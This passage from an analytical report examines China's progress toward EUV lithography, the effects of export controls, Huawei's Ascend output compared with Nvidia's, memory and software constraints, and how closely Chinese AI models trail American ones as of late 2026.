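Light from a plasma is only the start of a usable process. The table lists what must follow.

| Stage | What it requires | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | A source that runs steadily | Several sources, all well below commercial power |
| Printed pattern | Accurate mirrors, a clean mask, precise movement in a vacuum, a suitable photoresist | Laboratory patterns only; no known pattern from the Shenzhen machine |
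| Working chip | Dozens of well-aligned layers; etching and deposition that preserve the printed shapes | None known |
| Volume production | Hundreds of watts for months on end, high yield, a supply of masks and spare parts, many identical machines | No firm date |

Mirrors are probably the hardest part of printing a pattern. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads this work in China, had printed 32 nm lines with a small experimental EUV system by 2017, but such a system exposes a tiny area and does not have to align one layer with another. According to Jacobs, the institute sent EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors are still less accurate than Zeiss's. Engineers also have to keep tin and carbon off the mirrors.

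The photoresist introduces random errors. A photon (particle) of EUV light carries 14 times as much energy as one of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, some spots receive too little light by chance, and a wire may break or touch its neighbour. A higher dose reduces these errors but slows the machine unless the light source is stronger.

A factory also needs masks with almost no defects. Engineers draw the finest mask patterns with machines that use thousands of electron beams at once. Intel's subsidiary IMS and Japan's NuFlare make most of these machines, and American Affairs found no Chinese company with a proven equivalent. China might use imported machines already in the country, but it would still depend on foreign equipment to make masks even if its EUV machine worked.

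The later stages of development can take many years. AMD and IBM used an ASML prototype to make a working test chip in 2008, 11 years before the first phone with an EUV-made chip came out. A Chinese test chip in 2028 or 2030 would be an important achievement, but volume production could still be years away. If the remaining work took China half as long as it took ASML, large-scale production would begin in the mid-2030s.

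China has some advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approach to EUV works, and some helped develop it, so they should move faster, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* The state can also pay for chips that would be too expensive for an ordinary company to make. But ASML had Zeiss, Cymer and several leading chipmakers working with it, whereas China has to create many of its suppliers while it develops the machine.

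### Did export controls cause the progress?

Critics argue that the export controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had always lacked. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in 2023 that the controls would force China to innovate. CSIS concludes that they may achieve what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

China sought independence in chipmaking before the American controls on Huawei and on chipmaking tools, which came from 2018 onwards. It started a national programme for chipmaking equipment in 2008, which included the EUV research in Changchun. The Big Fund followed in 2014 and the 70% target in 2015.

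Chinese toolmakers gained market share faster after the US export controls. According to CSIS, they had only 10 to 15% of their home market beforehand, even though the Big Fund had existed for eight years by 2022. Their share therefore rose by at most about two percentage points a year on average over that time. At that rate, it would have reached at most 21% in 2025, but it reached 35%. Funding also grew. The Big Fund raised its second phase five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and its much larger third phase after the October 2022 rules.

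The difference of at least 14 points does not isolate the effect of the controls. Toolmakers often grow slowly for years and then quickly once their products become good enough, so their earlier pace may be a poor guide to how they would have grown without the controls. China was also building many factories for simpler chips, and CSIS thinks most of the toolmakers' gains came there. Those factories could still buy much of their equipment abroad, but fear of later restrictions may have made them switch suppliers, as some South Korean buyers of Japanese materials did.

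The memory maker YMTC lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022 and replaced many of the tools with machines from the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura. American Affairs reports that YMTC now has a production line with only Chinese tools. AMEC and Naura gained experience in a demanding factory that would otherwise probably have bought from Lam Research. SMIC, by contrast, had less need for a Chinese lithography machine on its 7 nm lines because it already owned enough ASML machines for them.

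China remains furthest behind in advanced lithography, where foreign governments have restricted sales most tightly. This weakens the critics' argument, because if controls were the main cause of Chinese companies' progress, those companies should have advanced most in the most restricted tools. Technical difficulty explains the present shares better. A fairer test would compare how much each share has changed since 2018, but consistent figures by type of tool do not go back that far.

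The controls could have slowed China's chipmakers while helping its toolmakers, so even a large benefit to toolmakers would not show that the controls failed. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and TSMC was using EUV in production a year later. With EUV machines, SMIC would probably be making denser chips today, at a higher yield, though it might have had more trouble using the machines than TSMC did.

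The value of the delay depends on how long China would otherwise have remained a customer. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that China's long-standing policy made indefinite dependence on Western technology unrealistic. On this view, the controls delayed China by several years but brought somewhat earlier competition. American Affairs argues that Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, so Washington created competitors that might otherwise have remained small. Nobody can know what China would have done without the controls, and the evidence from before them supports both positions. SMIC bought foreign tools whenever it could, while the government was already paying for alternatives.

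The effect of export controls may also differ between tools. In lithography, controls denied China a machine that it is still years from replacing. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies were close enough to their American competitors to benefit when those competitors had to leave. Restricting only lithography might have kept the etching and deposition markets open to American companies for longer, but it would also have made it easier for SMIC to expand its 7 nm production, which needs a lot of etching. Allowing the sales again would not fully restore the earlier market, because the 50% rule would still reserve much of the equipment in each new factory for Chinese suppliers, and chipmakers that have lost access to foreign tools once have reason to keep a domestic alternative.

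## Huawei and Nvidia: the gap in AI chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips but relies on SMIC to make the logic dies and increasingly on CXMT for memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster on average, so in H100-equivalents Huawei would produce 0.88 million and Nvidia 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

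### Estimating output from memory

Epoch AI considers memory scarcer than logic dies, so it identified each source of memory available to Huawei and calculated how many chips each source could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
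| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies. Each chip can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the H100's 1,979 trillion. The older 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's. The last column adds up to 0.87 million, close to the published total of 0.88 million.

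The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought HBM before the American controls took effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which comes to 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes a stack. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, allowing for a fifth of the packages failing. The remaining 45 million, approximately, would be enough for 280,000 of the 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000.

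The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI treated the unusually high revenue of two Samsung chip distributors that allegedly supply China as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted it to memory capacity at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this trade had stopped. Removing all the smuggled memory would lower Huawei's output to about 0.73 million H100-equivalents and raise the gap from 26-fold to 32-fold, so the gap is large with or without it.

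Huawei's finances suggest that the number of chips in the table could be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the company's forecast for 2026 at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan ($8,500) at the start of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), and Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, the 950PRs and 950DTs in the table would bring in almost $13 billion, excluding any 910C sales. But the revenue forecast relied on orders already received, so it may be too low.

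### Three or four years behind

If Nvidia's output has grown 2.5-fold every year, a 26-fold gap corresponds to a lag of ln(26) / ln(2.5), or 3.6 years. The industry grew about sixfold in 2023, so the actual lag is probably closer to three years. Both estimates also depend on peak arithmetic speed being the right measure of output.

The lag will stay the same only if Huawei grows as fast as Nvidia, and in 2026 it has not. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 chips in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. That is about 0.55 million H100-equivalents, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips increases only 1.6-fold in 2026. The number of chips nearly doubled, but a 950 has a lower peak rate than the 910C it replaces. If Huawei grew 1.6-fold and Nvidia 2.5-fold for another year, the gap would widen to about 41-fold, or four years.

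The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that mainly requires arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The chip has to read much of the model from memory again at each step of decode, so bandwidth usually sets the speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, with 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and puts its scarce HBM in the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 reaches 8 terabytes a second, twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, but has 6.75 times its peak rate at 4-bit arithmetic.

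In total, the chips in the table have about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply the equivalent of roughly 20 million for Nvidia, about 18 times as much. Chip designers have improved arithmetic faster than bandwidth, so being the same number of years behind produces a smaller gap in bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar. But the 950DT price is a guess, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised it by 60%.

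### Memory is the first limit

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. To see what Chinese memory alone could support, Epoch AI split Nvidia's advantage into two factors: the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
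|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9.1-fold |
| Computing power in total (the two multiplied) | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

The figures in the first row fall because CXMT is expanding. Under the estimate, CXMT starts 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The figures in the second row rise because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, weak chips will therefore hold Huawei back almost as much as the lack of memory. Using Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

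Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could help Huawei, but it wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied to it, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion.

Legal access to HBM would have made a large difference earlier. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies SMIC could produce. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. They also point out that China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls in trade talks, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

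Logic dies also appear to be scarce. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes. Huawei's Richard Yu has said that China lacks the advanced capacity to meet demand for both phone and AI chips, according to 虎嗅网. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists logic manufacturing and packaging alongside HBM as severe constraints. If logic manufacturing or packaging runs short before HBM does, Epoch AI's projections for Huawei are too high.

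Huawei reduced the demand on logic production by shrinking each chip's two dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. If both have the same number of defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula predicts that a larger share of the 950's dies will work.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of 665 mm² die | Yield of 400 mm² die | Chips per wafer, 950 compared with 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
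| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 2.2 times as many |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% | 3.7 times as many |

Each 950 has only two-thirds of the 910C's computing power, so the computing power from one wafer rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The smaller dies make most sense if SMIC's defect rate is high.

### More performance from each chip

Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. Little of that gain can come from smaller transistors. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, fits 224 million. The 970 will probably use SMIC's N+4, which should be about 20% denser than N+3. To quadruple performance with 1.2 times the density, Huawei would need a further 3.3-fold gain from other changes, mostly from making the dies larger or putting more of them in a package.

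China is good at packaging, since companies such as JCET have done it for foreign chipmakers for decades. But larger dies reduce yield, and a larger package wastes more good silicon and memory if it fails. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages. Between 2026 and 2028, TSMC plans to increase their maximum size from 5.5 to 14 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

In September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) and several Chinese outlets. The chip will perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. Nvidia's H100, which came out more than four years before the 960DT's planned launch, runs at the same rate.

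The new date would narrow one of the gaps that Epoch AI projected. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from 6.75-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027, based on 35,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin and 2,000 trillion for the Ascend 950. The 960DT should reach 4,000 trillion, which would make the gap about 9-fold. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT's memory bandwidth as 9.6 terabytes a second, more than the B300's but less than half of Rubin's 22. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, and so puts Huawei's chips about four years behind until at least 2029.

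### Linking more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs through a fast optical network, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack. At peak rates, the Huawei system performs about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations as 72 of Nvidia's B200s. But Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, so it uses more than twice the electricity per operation.

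In both systems, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, which is 900 gigabytes a second in Nvidia's and about 400 in Huawei's. Huawei cannot maintain full speed between all chips in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which should connect 8,192 chips. The design puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, but data for a distant chip passes through shared switches, where it may have to wait. The system works well if software can keep most traffic between nearby chips.

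Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system. They consist of many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. The chips then exchange many small messages, so low latency matters more than very high bandwidth.

Huawei's actual systems are still smaller than those it has planned. The machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (董, *华为全联接大会*). The Ascend 960 system it announced in September has 4,096 (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), compared with 15,488 in the earlier roadmap. Huawei says its networking raises the share of peak arithmetic capacity that a 100,000-chip cluster uses from 20% to 35%, which would yield 1.75 times as much useful work from the same chips. It has not published the figures outsiders would need to check how the network performs between distant chips.

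Nvidia has less need for large groups because each of its GPUs is more powerful. It is still expanding them, to 576 GPUs with Rubin Ultra and perhaps 1,152 with Feynman, the generation due in 2028. The larger Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028 as well. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real use to say that they make up for its weaker chips.

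### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit above each square millimetre of the package. Some signals also travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power. The factory has to join the dies by hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads on the two surfaces directly together. This allows far more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM.

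Huawei is starting with phone processors. It says folding parts of its 2026 Kirin chip raised density by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. It also reports 41% lower power and a 13% higher clock speed, but it measured these at different voltages, so a user cannot have both at once.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone die has a yield of 70%, so a stack of two has a 49% chance of containing only good dies. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die yields 12%, and a stack of two has about a 1.5% chance. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it has to place each die individually. Heat is another obstacle. A phone processor gives off perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, and the lower die's heat has to escape through the upper die or the package.

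China can buy most of the machines for bonding two layers, because export controls do not cover them. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia should start selling stacked logic. If Nvidia's Feynman has two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process, as reports suggest, it will fit over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year as Feynman, will fit about 137 million.

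### CUDA and CANN

CUDA, introduced by Nvidia in 2007, is the software platform programmers use to run general calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. It includes a compiler, which translates programs into the GPU's instructions, and libraries of small programs called kernels for tasks such as multiplying matrices and passing data between chips. Most AI developers rarely work with these kernels directly, because they write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls them automatically. A rival chip needs its own kernels, tuned to its circuits and memory, before the same code will run well on it.

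The quality of this software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is more than ten years younger. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes developers' complaints about CANN's bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert their code. Earlier Ascend chips were also hard to program because each instruction applied to a long row of numbers. The Ascend 950 adds support for CUDA's approach, in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads together.

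DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with Huawei's engineers on site, DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Training is harder to support than answering users' questions because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can stop them all. A finished model can run on many separate groups of chips, each serving different users.

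By late 2026 DeepSeek was running trained models on large numbers of Ascend chips. It released V4 in April with optimisations for Ascend, and it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the total Epoch AI estimates for 2026. In October it published DeepInfer, its software for running models, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it published the Ascend code it uses in production.

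凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own figures for its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, a typical user waits 277 milliseconds for the first token and then receives about 138 tokens a second. Each chip processes 26,000 prompt tokens a second, or 930,000 including those whose results were already stored. The larger figure mostly reflects how people used the model, since 97.2% of the prompt tokens were repeats.

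MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300. Downing (2026) explains in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* that M4 moves some of its working data from HBM to ordinary solid-state drives. The comparison is between different models, and M4 might run even faster on a GB300, so the result is better evidence of MiniMax's skill in saving memory than of equal performance between the chips.

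Chinese companies are also training some models on Ascend. Huawei counts more than 40, according to *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026), but the count doesn't show how large they are. Leading developers such as DeepSeek still train mostly on Nvidia chips, The Straits Times reports. CANN had about 5,200 active developers a month in September, 61% of them from outside Huawei. Tom's Hardware's figure of more than four million developers probably refers to Kunpeng, Huawei's line of general-purpose processors, for which 黄 reports 4.16 million.

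CANN could improve quickly. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept finding its faults, and Huawei now has such customers too. They have few other chips to turn to, and many publish their code.

### Does losing China strengthen Nvidia's rival?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls gave Huawei a market that Nvidia would have kept. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share was 66% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, and forecasts that it will fall to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rises to about 50%. Huang said in the spring of 2026 that Nvidia's share had "dropped to zero", although the company later sold some H200s in China.

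According to this argument, every sale Nvidia loses to Huawei helps pay for Huawei's next chip, and the customer's programmers start writing for Huawei's CANN software instead of Nvidia's CUDA. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia gave a similar warning about competitors gaining customers and developers.

Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. Its rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said in October that, by Huawei's data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but that supply fell far short of demand. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported the shortage in August. Prices have also risen, with the 950PR going from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. If Huawei would sell its whole output even with Nvidia in the market, keeping Nvidia out does not produce more Ascend chips this year and leaves China with less computing power.

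The reply is convincing for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, because high prices and guaranteed buyers help Huawei, SMIC and CXMT pay for new factories. Huang's argument is strongest on software, since customers who have rewritten their code for Ascend will find it easier to stay. DeepSeek supports both kinds of chip, which limits this effect by making it easier to switch in either direction. Beijing also restricted H200 imports after Washington had approved them, so American controls alone do not explain Nvidia's losses.

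So far, the lost market has not slowed Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier. At that rate, Nvidia needs about 12 days to take in the $12 billion that Huawei expects from AI chips all year.

### A large share of a small market

Huawei can have half of the Chinese market even though its output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, because the market share covers only chips sold in China, while Nvidia supplies customers worldwide. If Huawei's 0.88 million H100-equivalents were half of China's purchases, the whole Chinese market would equal about 8% of Nvidia's production.

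China's self-sufficiency rate, the share of its chips that come from domestic companies, can also rise without domestic production increasing. Suppose Chinese companies make 0.9 million H100-equivalents and the country imports another 0.9 million, for a rate of 50%. If imports then fall to 0.1 million, the rate rises to 90%, but China gets 44% less new computing power. Analysts expect domestic companies to reach a 90% share, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

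The rate also counts chips with foreign parts as domestic. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign HBM, and that those chips provide more than 40% of its computing power. Some 910Cs may also contain the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through other companies.

### Forecasts to 2030

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is. In September 2025 they predicted that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for chips using Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. The forecasts differ mainly because of the 950PR, a chip with slower memory that Huawei designed for the one stage where bandwidth matters less. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but customers bought the chip.

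Epoch AI's view of Huawei has become less favourable in one respect. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's best chip was three times as fast as Huawei's at 16-bit arithmetic, and that Huawei might match Nvidia's memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation. Huawei's next generation had half of Nvidia's bandwidth. The gap in arithmetic widened to about fivefold at 8 bits, assuming that Nvidia's B300 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as is usual. Their broader prediction that China would stay at least one generation behind has been correct so far.

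Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, is more optimistic. He argues that whole systems matter more than single chips, and that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's results give some support to this view when it comes to running models, and Epoch AI accepts that Huawei's systems could do better than their specifications suggest. But Chan's argument is about how much work each chip does, and better systems do not provide the memory needed to make more chips.

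The specifications of Nvidia's future chips are also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes of memory, although Nvidia originally planned about a terabyte and may go as low as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Rubin Ultra could perform the same as Rubin, up to twice as well, or anywhere in between. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold in every year to 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

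Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is rough and rests on generous assumptions. Chinese companies would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, about eight times CXMT's capacity in 2025, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Even the top of that range is below the 23 million Nvidia is making in 2026, so Huawei would be more than four years behind in output, a longer lag than it has today.

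## What a lead in chips is worth in AI

Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months, even though Chinese AI chips are years behind and Chinese companies have far fewer chips. If model quality depended only on chips, a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power should be further behind.

### Two gaps of different size

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on the same index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had scored as high 93 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in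 January 2025, and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is also Chinese. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. They note that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming tasks as leading American models. R1's 130 days therefore probably understated its real lag. The true gap could be larger, because American companies may have stronger models that they have not released, or smaller, because some Chinese companies now keep their best models proprietary.

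The gap in computing power is much wider, with the United States receiving about seven times as much as China since 2022. Yam News (2026) reports that the American share of new computing power was 72% over the whole period and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

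| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents, millions | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The chips inside China come to 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Rented chips raise the total to 2.8 million, or 14%. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's models need for training and use, gave the same total, though ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

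Single sites differ even more than national totals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the chips could use. They inferred the likely chip types from Huawei's sales records. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

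The next table converts the gaps into years, assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year for total computing power and 1.6-fold for a single chip.

| What is compared | Gap | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general tests | | 3 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | | 6–7 months |
| Computing power received since 2022 | 7-fold | 2.2 years |
| Largest AI data centres | About 14-fold | 2.9 years |
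| Huawei's output and Nvidia's | 26-fold | 3–3.6 years |
| Peak speed of the best chip | 6.75-fold | 4 years |

### How Chinese developers stay close

National totals exaggerate the gap between the companies that train the leading models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. He guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many, but he expected export controls to make that gap much larger in the next generation of data centres. The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 fits his forecast, although the two sites belong to different kinds of company.

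Chinese developers built their position in AI on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Many of those chips still work. China also bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure leaves out their fast memory. Training on Chinese chips may now be getting easier. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

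Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The biggest known source is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. The chips' distance from China should matter little for training, because they mainly exchange data with one another. ChinaTalk still doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on chips rented abroad, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. However, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

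Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the amount needed for a given result fell about fourfold a year. A follower benefits by waiting:

saving = 4^(years behind)

To match the leader's model, a company three months behind would need about 70% of the computing power the leader used, and one six months behind would need half. A company with a ninth of the leader's computing power would have to wait 1.6 years. Ordinary progress in efficiency therefore cannot explain a lag of only three months if the leader uses nine times as much computing power for training. Either the leading Chinese companies have more computing power for training than the national figures indicate, or they are getting a lot of help from elsewhere.

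Some of that help comes from published research and from seeing that a method works. Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with its o1 model a few months before. The new training stage, in which a model practises reasoning and is rewarded for correct answers, was still cheap, so several companies could copy it. He expected this to end quickly as companies spent more on that stage. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, about half of R1's lag. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, which American companies can use.

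Another source of help is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of creating training data. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. It competes with those companies and has an interest in restrictions on them, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The size of the effect is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

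Distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead, because the follower must wait for access to the stronger model. It could also make Chinese progress depend on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those based on China's own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American models in research. If this group accounts for much of China's progress, slower progress at the American frontier would slow China as well.

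### Users, agents and experiments

A company can train a model once and copy it at almost no cost, but each copy needs chips to run. A shortage of chips should therefore limit how widely a country can use AI more than it limits how good the country's best model is.

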